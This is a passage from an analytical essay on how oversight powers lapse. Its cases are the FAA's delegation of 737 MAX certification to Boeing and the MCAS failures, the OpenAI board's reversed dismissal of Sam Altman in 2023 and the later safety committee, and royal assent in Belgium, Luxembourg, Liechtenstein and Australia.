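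In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, a programme under which it delegates to companies instead of individuals. Each company chooses and manages the people who act for the FAA. Boeing had about 1,500 of these *authorised representatives*, whom it paid and supervised. According to Dostert, it also required them to get permission before contacting the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

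These survey figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. According to the report, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91, so its share of the tasks had fallen from 68 to 13 percent. The FAA still made the final decision, and it was supposed to keep direct control of new or safety-critical designs. Twelve tasks might have been enough if they had been well chosen, but they did not include the software involved in the crashes.

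The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees. Twenty-four were engineers, only six of them senior, which meant one engineer for about every 60 authorised representatives. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, three unions representing FAA staff objected to a plan to move effort from early review to audits after approval. They warned that the audits were unlikely to find unsafe features, which would by then be in aircraft carrying passengers.

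### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moves the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

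In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them did.

In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. They noted in their minutes that emphasising a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan. Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid extra training. It had promised Southwest Airlines, which had firm orders for 200 aircraft, a discount of at least $1 million on each if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots moving from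 the previous 737.

Boeing presented MCAS only briefly in its earliest meetings with the FAA, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. The system was then meant for rare, high-speed conditions. In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let it act at lower speeds, within normal flight, and move the stabiliser further. Dostert says the change quadrupled its authority. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures. Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA staff who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

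Three months later, and more than two years before the first crash, MCAS worked against a pilot's inputs during a test flight. An authorised representative, who had authority to act for the regulator, raised concerns about faulty sensor data. Boeing colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA. The representative had the skill and information to identify the danger, but little standing among colleagues who wanted to keep to the schedule.

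Some people at Boeing did not know the risks either. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign, told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. An FAA official who asked Teal about the risks might have received an honest answer that omitted them.

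### Which FAA staff knew about the redesign

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced what three parts of the FAA knew about the 2016 change.

| Part of the FAA | Its job | What its staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| Test pilots in the Seattle certification office | Checking how the aircraft handles | Knew about the redesign from flight tests but did not tell other offices |
| Boeing oversight office | Supervising the work delegated to Boeing | Had delegated MCAS to Boeing and learned of the redesign after the first crash |
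| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Setting pilot training requirements | Agreed to remove MCAS from the manual and learned of the redesign after the first crash |

The Transportation Department's inspector general gave a slightly different account in 2021. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that Boeing did mention the change in briefings to various FAA staff but minimised its significance. The inspector general also found that the FAA relied on manufacturers to say which changes from earlier models were significant. Boeing did not list MCAS among them, so the FAA did not focus on it. The surveillance court's judges depend on the government in a similar way, but the FAA could have sent its own engineers to check.

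The FAA initially kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it. Dostert says a manager in the oversight office blamed limited resources and a tight schedule. The official summary of the Department of Transportation OIG's 2021 review, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concludes that the FAA and Boeing followed the established certification process.

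The House committee thinks that FAA specialists would probably have recognised the danger if they had known all the details. That is plausible, but the test pilots knew about the redesign and the approval still went ahead. A reviewer also had to realise that one bad sensor could set off the stronger version of MCAS, and that a pilot might take ten seconds to react. An international panel of aviation authorities, quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*, concluded more narrowly that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently involved, but that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently.

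### Specialists who objected and lost

FAA specialists had too little information to object to MCAS, but they did object to other Boeing designs, and their managers overruled them. One dispute was about the 737 MAX's rudder cables. Dostert says about a dozen FAA safety engineers and managers were concerned that damage to the rudder controls could be catastrophic. Another dispute was about lightning protection on the Boeing 787. These disputes suggest that a specialist who had understood MCAS might still have failed to stop it, though they do not explain the two crashes.

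An earlier dispute over the 787 shows that the specialists could be right. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), former FAA engineer Michael Collins recalls that a colleague warned managers of the fire risk if the aircraft's lithium-ion battery had no fireproof enclosure. The FAA certified the 787 without one. It grounded the aircraft after battery fires in January 2013, then required changes that included a steel box like the one the colleague had proposed.

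An FAA survey of its aviation safety staff from October 2019 to February 2020 suggests that such frustration was common. In the aircraft certification branch, 56 percent of respondents thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. However, only a quarter of the staff responded, and the survey took place after both crashes, when unhappy employees may have been especially keen to reply. Across the whole safety organisation, 71 percent of respondents said their immediate manager supported safety, so they seem to have been more worried about senior leaders.

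### After the first crash

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it. Because the FAA had already certified the 737 MAX, the plane would stay in service unless the agency acted to ground it, whereas before certification it could not carry passengers without the agency's approval.

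The FAA issued an emergency directive to pilots in November. FAA staff had mentioned MCAS in a draft of it but deleted the reference. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software.

The estimate of 15 crashes covered the fleet's whole lifetime, so it is a poor guide to the risk over the next few months. If the crashes were spread evenly over 40 years, there would be one every 32 months, or about a one-in-seven chance of a crash in any five-month period. The chance would have been lower in the early months because the fleet was still small. The FAA may reasonably have expected the fix to arrive before another crash. But the risk was still very high for an airliner, at a time when US airlines had suffered one passenger death in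 nine years.

The estimate also depended on how pilots would respond. According to HSToday, a later inspector general's review found that the FAA lacked measured data on how pilots react to abnormal situations. Boeing's ten-second test would have been useful data of this kind.

FAA engineers examined MCAS in detail only after this crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). In December, Boeing told them it had not repeated its failure analysis after the redesign. The FAA began asking detailed questions in meetings the following month. It then drafted a report concluding that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment.

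That conclusion was arguably reason enough to suspend the aircraft's approval, since the FAA had certified a system that its own reviewers could not have understood from the documents. But FAA managers still had the report when the second crash happened, and they never finished it because they considered it "overtaken by events". The engineers had recovered much of the missing information in only a few months, but their findings did not lead the FAA to suspend the approval.

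### The grounding in March 2019

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada, among others, soon grounded the 737 MAX. The FAA at first said it did not have the data to justify doing so, then issued its own order on 13 March after finding similarities between the two crashes. The order held for 20 months, so the FAA did revive its veto, but only after a second crash and after other regulators had acted.

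Those regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's certification and probably knew less about the aircraft than the FAA did, but they required less proof to ground it. They treated two similar crashes of a new model as sufficient reason to stop flights until someone could explain them, while the FAA first wanted evidence that the crashes were connected. Dostert points out that the FAA had taken the more cautious approach in 1979, when it grounded the DC-10 after a crash in Chicago until investigators knew the cause.

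Dostert also disputes that the FAA lacked data. He writes that its Seattle certification office had produced an analysis supporting grounding, which the office's acting manager sent to senior officials in Washington. If so, the FAA had the necessary information, but the people who understood it lacked enough standing with the decision-makers. Dostert is only one witness, and his paper argues for reform. Disuse of the power to ground aircraft is a weak explanation for the delay, because the FAA had grounded the 787 only six years earlier.

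### Twenty months of re-examination

The FAA did not clear the redesigned aircraft until 18 November 2020, though many people had at first expected a quick software fix. HSToday notes that this time the agency itself decided whether the design changes met its rules, instead of delegating those decisions to Boeing. Boeing said in September 2020 that the revised design had received more than 375,000 engineering and test hours and 1,300 test flights, according to Business Jet Traveler's *House Report Blasts Boeing, FAA for 737 Max Failures*.

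The oversight office's 24 engineers, each working 2,000 hours a year, would have needed nearly eight years to work that many hours. The total includes Boeing's own work, so it does not measure the FAA's workload, but it may help explain why the FAA could take back decision-making long before it could replace Boeing's analysis.

The re-examination was not fully independent either. A Senate Commerce Committee inquiry found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The test result that Boeing had kept from the FAA during the original certification also concerned reaction time.

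In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each company representative itself and to provide safety advisers the representatives can communicate with directly. It also bars the FAA from delegating work on safety-critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. By contrast, Dostert says a 2018 law required the FAA to delegate work to authorised companies unless the agency could show a need to keep the work.

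The FAA regained expertise more slowly than legal control. In February 2021 the inspector general reported that the oversight office had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers. The office had barely grown since 2019. The FAA then missed a September 2021 deadline to review whether its workforce had the right skills. It accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations but set target dates almost five years away for many. The official summary still lists two as open. One is to keep formal records of approvals by the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which had let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual.

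Changing the formal structure did not remove pressure on Boeing's representatives. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the FAA settled with Boeing for $1.21 million over two cases that included allegations of undue pressure or interference. The 2020 law allows larger penalties, but a representative whose salary and promotion depend on Boeing may still hesitate to delay one of its aircraft.

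### Could the FAA check everything itself?

Delegation has serious defenders. FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports the findings of a five-member expert committee that Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao appointed after the crashes. The committee judged the certification system effective and warned that radical changes could damage the collaboration and expertise it depends on. It also recommended improvements, including better workforce planning and requiring manufacturers to adopt formal systems for managing safety risks. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, replied that 346 people had died because the system failed.

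Defenders of delegation can cite an impressive safety record, although most of it comes from flights in older designs, many of which predated the company-wide delegation system. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, said in May 2019 that US airlines had carried seven billion passengers on 90 million flights over ten years with one death. The Senate committee's whistleblower report names two large airliners that the FAA certified under the system, the 787 and the 737 MAX, and the FAA later grounded both. Two designs are too few to condemn the system, especially as delegation did not cause every problem with them, but they are more relevant to the next certification than millions of uneventful flights in older aircraft.

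Cost is a stronger objection to ending delegation. Elwell told Congress that the FAA would need 10,000 more engineers and $1.8 billion to take over the work. Dostert answers that the FAA had fewer staff in its Seattle certification office when it certified the Boeing 757, 767, 777 and 747-400 than it had when he wrote. But the FAA used company engineers for those aircraft too, so his comparison supports the older form of delegation and does not show that the agency could do all the work itself. Modern aircraft also have more complex software than those models did.

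A few FAA engineers with the full design, the simulator results and enough time might have found the MCAS problem without repeating all of Boeing's work. But the FAA would have had to pick MCAS out of thousands of changes, and Boeing had presented it as minor. The FAA could choose some supposedly minor changes at random for full review, and examine any system that can move the aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. This would take far less work than a complete second review, and Boeing would not know in advance which descriptions the FAA would check.

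### The door plug and the return of delegated work

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug, which covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that type the next day. Later that month it let them fly again after inspections, but barred Boeing from making more than 38 of its 737 MAX aircraft a month.

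The FAA acted much faster than in 2019, although the decision was easier. The missing panel was obvious, inspectors could look for the same fault on other aircraft, and the grounding did not require the FAA to admit that it had misunderstood a design. The production limit also gave the FAA a favourable default, because Boeing could not expand output until the agency agreed.

The FAA has since relaxed some of these controls. In May 2025 it granted a three-year renewal of Boeing's authority to act on its behalf, and in October 2025 it raised the production limit to 42 aircraft a month. The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. From 29 September 2025, the FAA let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternate weeks with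 the FAA.

The FAA said the arrangement would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production. Certifying aircraft in alternate weeks should also keep them in practice and let them compare those aircraft with the ones Boeing certifies. But the work Boeing regained in September 2025 is checking that each aircraft matches its design, and MCAS was part of the design the FAA had approved for the aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019.

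## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman, 2023

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board's legal right to dismiss him was as clear as the FAA's right to ground the 737 MAX, which airlines stopped flying when the FAA ordered it.

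Much of the evidence comes from the 2026 trial of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman and others of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competing AI business. Altman, several former directors and Microsoft's chief executive testified under oath, though more than two years after the events and often with a reputation to defend.

### A board with full legal power

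OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Microsoft invested $13 billion in the subsidiary, but the nonprofit's board still governed the whole enterprise. When it announced Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) noted that most directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity.

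The directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had understood the structure as a way to resist pressure from investors (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). David Schizer, a law professor and paid expert witness for Musk's lawyers, told the jury that a nonprofit board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing its mission.

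Dismissal is a stronger power than a veto because it removes the person who drafts proposals, while a veto stops only one proposal. The case is still relevant to vetoes because using either power requires the same skill, information and standing. People who can make a board reverse a dismissal can probably make it reverse a veto too. But employees would have had less reason to rebel if the board had blocked a single product, so it may have had enough standing to do that.

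Whether the board's power had lapsed is also debatable. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who sees no evidence that the nonprofit ever imposed its values on the for-profit. But there could have been private objections he didn't know about, just as the surveillance court's approval figures don't reflect its telephone calls.

### What the directors knew

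Helen Toner, a director who worked at a Georgetown University research centre, learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). She had concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about the lack of notice. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her account fits Toner's on this point.

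Internal reviewers may have had a similar problem. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reports that she called this statement false. If she is right, the statement could have kept the safety board from reviewing the model and objecting to it.

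The independent directors therefore turned to two people who worked for Altman. One was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and also a director, who wrote a 52-page memo at their request. It accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

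Murati supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots. She also passed on a claim she had heard from another executive, that Altman had lost an earlier job for similar behaviour. Sutskever did not check it with that executive. He also never spoke to the lawyer at the centre of the memo's account of the safety review. He testified that he later realised he had only thought he knew what happened, and said he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

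The board had a source of facts besides Altman, but it was narrow. Murati and Sutskever were not independent witnesses on every point, just as two Patriot batteries with the same radar and software were not independent checks on each other. The directors also had their own dealings with Altman. They had discovered that he had not been entirely candid with them about his interest in an OpenAI startup fund, according to Field and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

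### From dismissal to return in five days

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). They were four of the board's six members, and the other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman.

The board announced the decision on Friday. Its only stated reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it gave no example. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay in his job. Fortune (2023) reported that he resigned within hours. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had received no warning.

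By Saturday, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers preparing the paperwork for a new company for Altman's team, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. McCauley testified that directors were hearing reports that Altman and Brockman had told employees on calls that there had been an "evil coup".

On Sunday the board publicly stood by its decision in a statement that Murati would not sign. According to Toner, Murati had told the directors that she did not want to be interim chief executive unless they could legitimise the dismissal. That night they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. D'Angelo had been looking for a compromise, but Altman told Murati by text that he and Nadella had rejected it.

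Nadella offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman at Microsoft. Within days, more than 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept the offer. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, had signed by early Monday.

The board gave in later that week, ending its attempt to revive its lapsed veto by dismissing Altman. Altman returned, and three of the four directors resigned, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. D'Angelo stayed, and Altman and Nadella exchanged texts about who should join the new board.

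### Mass exit as an answer to a refusal

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to keep Altman out, and he could return only with their agreement. Nobody overrode them, whereas governments have sometimes reversed or ignored refusals by heads of state and legislatures. Employees did not need to dispute the board's power, because they could make it worthless by leaving. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior loses real authority when her subordinate knows more than she does, but OpenAI's directors lost it because their subordinates could go elsewhere.

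Employees who quit with nowhere to go would have hurt themselves as well as the company, and might have scattered among its competitors. Microsoft's offer of jobs made leaving easier and would let them stay together. It also changed what the board would gain by holding firm. The worst outcome had probably been OpenAI's collapse, but now much the same people could continue their work under Altman at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission.

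This may explain why the directors could not simply accept the loss. At a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think these were extreme enough. Toner's position is coherent if the mission is to make AGI safe rather than to preserve one company, but it is much less persuasive if the company's staff would carry on at Microsoft. Murati told Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit, and only wanted him not to be in charge of AGI. If so, Microsoft's offer threatened their aim more directly than the resignations did.

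Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Signing a letter is easier than changing jobs, and some may have signed because their colleagues did. But the directors could not find out without risking the whole company.

### Three explanations for the reversal

Poor preparation contributed. Toner testified that the directors did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side, look at their personnel files, or consult Microsoft or other investors. Nadella could not get clear answers about the board's reasons and called the episode "amateur city". Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. No outside deadline forced the haste, and Sutskever had been considering his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

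The board's most damaging omission was probably its failure to secure Murati's public support. The directors had relied on her evidence and explained their reasons to her, yet she did not tell her team about her part in the decision. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati counters that the board had not been transparent or followed a trustworthy process. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

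Better preparation would have carried risks. Consulting Microsoft or interviewing Altman would have given him time to organise against the directors, which Sutskever feared. A detailed public statement might also have exposed Murati as a source. Still, the board could have asked her before Friday whether she would defend the decision to employees, and waited if she said no.

The second explanation, dependence on staff and investors, better accounts for the speed of the reversal. Nadella said he feared that employees would leave en masse, which would have been bad for OpenAI and "obviously bad for Microsoft", as The American Bazaar (2026) reports. He also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting or joining a rival. He would have had these motives even if the board had explained its decision well. But a well-documented case might have persuaded some employees to stay, and the threat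 depended on how many would leave. I would not assign the failure to one cause, since poor communication helped create the rebellion and dependence made it decisive.

The decision to dismiss Altman may also have been wrong on its merits. Altman testified that he is "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Newsday (2026), and disagreed with the witnesses who called him dishonest. Murati said he was sometimes deceptive, but she wanted him to remain chief executive and said her concerns were entirely about management. The gaps in Sutskever's memo also weaken the directors' case. But Toner and McCauley described Altman's long pattern of dishonesty and resistance to oversight, and Murati stood by her criticisms even after helping to bring him back.

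The staff's support for Altman does not show who was right. Most of the people who signed had probably not seen the memo, and they could reasonably want to save the company whatever they thought of his candour. A board that cannot trust its chief executive's reports cannot do its job, so it has a strong reason to dismiss him even before it can prove a particular lie. But to rely on that reason, the directors had to explain to people who still trusted Altman why they no longer did.

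### What the trial decided

The court did not rule on whether the board was justified in dismissing Altman. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not decide the merits of his complaint about OpenAI's change of structure either (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026).

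### A narrower veto since 2025

The failed dismissal set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 the company proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed it to change the plan. The version completed in October 2025 keeps the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in charge of some decisions.

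The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. But it no longer has the management-level control it had in 2023, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a critic of the conversion. To remove a chief executive whom the company's board wanted to keep, the foundation would presumably have to replace directors first.

In exchange, the foundation has something closer to an ordinary veto. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The memorandum mentions both an approval right and a power to halt releases, and Not For Private Gain notes that a non-public document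 apparently sets out the committee's full powers, so it is unclear whether a release needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects.

The new terms address some of the old board's weaknesses. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend all the company's board meetings and must receive the safety information its directors get, so he should hear of major releases from the company rather than from social media. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who led OpenAI's work on aligning AI with human interests until 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. He at least seems willing to disagree with the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

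The foundation board's independence from the company is weaker. When the restructuring closed, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Christiano is now also on the foundation's board but not the company's. A director on both boards would have to overrule a plan they may already have approved at the company.

Other shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. At closing, the foundation held 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors 47 percent. If votes were proportional to those stakes, removing a director against the foundation's wishes would require Microsoft's votes and about 84 percent of the votes held by employees and other investors.

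The attorneys general can sue if OpenAI breaks its commitments, but none of these terms prevents employees from leaving en masse. Halting one model would probably anger them less than dismissing a popular chief executive did, and the committee can point to a written power that two states negotiated. Employees might still threaten to leave if the halt looked permanent or a competitor was about to release a similar model.

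The committee also needs employees who will tell it what managers leave out, as Murati and Sutskever did for the board in 2023. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote to the committee that the company's handling of the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. These assessors could give the committee facts without relying on employees to speak up, provided that they report to the committee and not only to management.

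## Heads of state whose assent had become automatic

OpenAI's employees made Altman's dismissal too damaging for the board to uphold, but they did not deny that the board could dismiss him. A king who refuses to sign a bill may face a more basic objection. In most constitutional monarchies a bill still needs his signature, but almost everyone, often including the king, believes he has no right to withhold it.

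### How a power lapses while its text stays the same

The legal blog Head of Legal explains that a British monarch can legally refuse assent to a bill and so stop it from becoming law. But the monarch, ministers, members of parliament and the public all regard assent as an obligation. The blog dates the last refusal to 1707, under Queen Anne (1708 by the modern calendar).

Lawyers call such an obligation a *constitutional convention*. *Conventions in Court* (Vermeule, 2013) defines conventions as unwritten rules of political behaviour that people widely acknowledge and regularly follow out of a sense of obligation. That sense is thin when officials obey only because they fear retaliation, public anger or electoral defeat, and thick when they believe that obeying is right, sometimes so firmly that breaking the rule does not occur to them. An outsider can hardly tell the two apart, because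 a king will sign bills whether he fears losing his throne or believes in parliamentary democracy.

Vermeule supports the prevailing Commonwealth view that courts may recognise a convention but should not enforce it. A royal refusal could therefore be "legal but unconstitutional", and any punishment for it would come from politicians and voters.

Conventions can change quickly, because a single departure can end one or lead others to turn it into law. By convention, American presidents sent Congress their State of the Union message in writing until Woodrow Wilson delivered his in person, and the convention now requires a speech. Franklin Roosevelt broke the two-term convention by winning a third term in 1940, and the country later wrote the limit into its constitution.

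In *Los métodos de la reforma informal*, Albert (2019) describes a more complete loss, which he calls constitutional desuetude. A written constitutional rule no longer binds politicians because their predecessors deliberately left it unused for a long time and publicly repudiated it. Politicians come to feel bound instead by an unwritten rule against using the power. The text remains in the constitution but has lost its political validity.

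Disuse alone does not meet this definition. Albert treats the Australian Governor-General's power to dismiss a government as dormant, because its designers meant it for rare use. He also distinguishes desuetude from "atrophy", which can happen to powers under unwritten constitutions too.

Vermeule used the same word in the title of *The Atrophy of Constitutional Powers*, which appeared in the Oxford Journal of Legal Studies (2012). His later definition of conventions suggests one way a power could atrophy. Each time the monarch signs a bill, other people become more confident that the monarch will sign the next one, so a refusal would surprise more of them and do the monarch more harm. Fear of that harm then makes the monarch more likely to sign the next bill, whatever the monarch thinks of it.

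Others can also bypass a veto. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. According to Albert, presidents made about 30 international agreements without the Senate in the Constitution's first fifty years, and about 15,000 in a more recent fifty-year period. The Senate can still reject any treaty it receives, but presidents no longer need to send it most of their agreements.

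### A Belgian king steps aside

In March 1990 the Belgian parliament passed a bill that allowed abortion under certain conditions. King Baudouin, a devout Catholic who had reigned since 1951, wrote to the prime minister, Wilfried Martens, that he could not sign it. He asked whether freedom of conscience applied to every Belgian except the king. But he did not want to obstruct parliament, so he also asked the government to find a lawful way for the bill to take effect without him.

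The ministers used an article of the constitution that deals with a king who is unable to reign. Their predecessors had invoked it in 1940, when Leopold III was a prisoner of the Germans. On the night of 3 April 1990 the ministers declared Baudouin unable to reign, took over his powers and signed the law themselves. About a day and a half later, on 5 April, parliament declared that he could reign again.

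Baudouin's refusal to sign was barely an attempt to revive the veto, because he was trying to keep his name off the law, not to stop it. Declaring him unable to reign also stretched the constitution, since he had written a letter explaining his objections and was plainly able to reign. But it spared Belgium a constitutional amendment. The constitution still requires the king's assent, and future governments have a precedent for managing without it.

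### Luxembourg removes the Grand Duke's approval

In December 2008 Jean-Claude Juncker, the prime minister of Luxembourg, announced that Grand Duke Henri would not approve a bill to legalise euthanasia. Henri gave reasons of conscience. Although Juncker and his party had opposed the bill, Juncker proposed to take away the Grand Duke's power to refuse.

Luxembourg's constitution said that the Grand Duke approved and promulgated laws. After Grand Duke Henri refused to approve a euthanasia law, parliament amended the constitution in March 2009 to remove approval and leave only promulgation, the formal declaration that a law has been properly passed. Henri promulgated the euthanasia law within days. His refusal had delayed it by at most about three months.

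Henri's standing was so weak that even a prime minister who agreed with him about euthanasia would not support his refusal. His successors lost the power too, so a future Grand Duke could not use it even to stop a bill that nearly everyone opposed. A reviewer who uses a lapsed veto on a proposal that most people support therefore risks losing the veto for later cases as well as the immediate dispute.

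A head of state can threaten a veto and keep it, however. Before a 2011 referendum in Liechtenstein on legalising abortion, Prince Alois said he would refuse assent even if voters approved the proposal. They narrowly rejected it. A year later, 76 percent voted against ending the prince's veto over referendum results. Liechtenstein's princes had never withdrawn from politics as Luxembourg's grand dukes had, and many voters probably therefore saw the threat as a normal use of the office. In other countries, voters may have no say in whether a veto survives, as when the US Supreme Court struck down Congress's legislative veto in 1983.

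### The dismissal of an Australian government

Australia's Governor-General represents the monarch and normally follows the prime minister's advice. The constitution allows the Governor-General to dismiss ministers at will, but no Governor-General dismissed a federal government from the country's foundation in 1901 until 1975.

In October 1975 the Australian opposition used its control of the Senate to delay the bills that funded the government. It demanded a general election, and the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, refused to call one. Public money would have run out within weeks. On 11 November the Governor-General, Sir John Kerr, dismissed Whitlam and made the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, caretaker prime minister on condition that he get the funding bills passed and call an election.

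The Senate passed the bills that afternoon. The House of Representatives, where Whitlam still had a majority, voted no confidence in Fraser by 64 to 54. Kerr dissolved parliament before he would see the Speaker, who was waiting to deliver the House's message. Fraser won the election on 13 December by a large majority.

Kerr's dismissal of Whitlam held. Whitlam denounced him but left office, and officials took instructions from Fraser, who had agreed to serve and could get the money through the Senate. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, chose an interim chief executive who soon joined the campaign to reverse their decision. Kerr's decision also had to hold for only 32 days before voters could choose a government.

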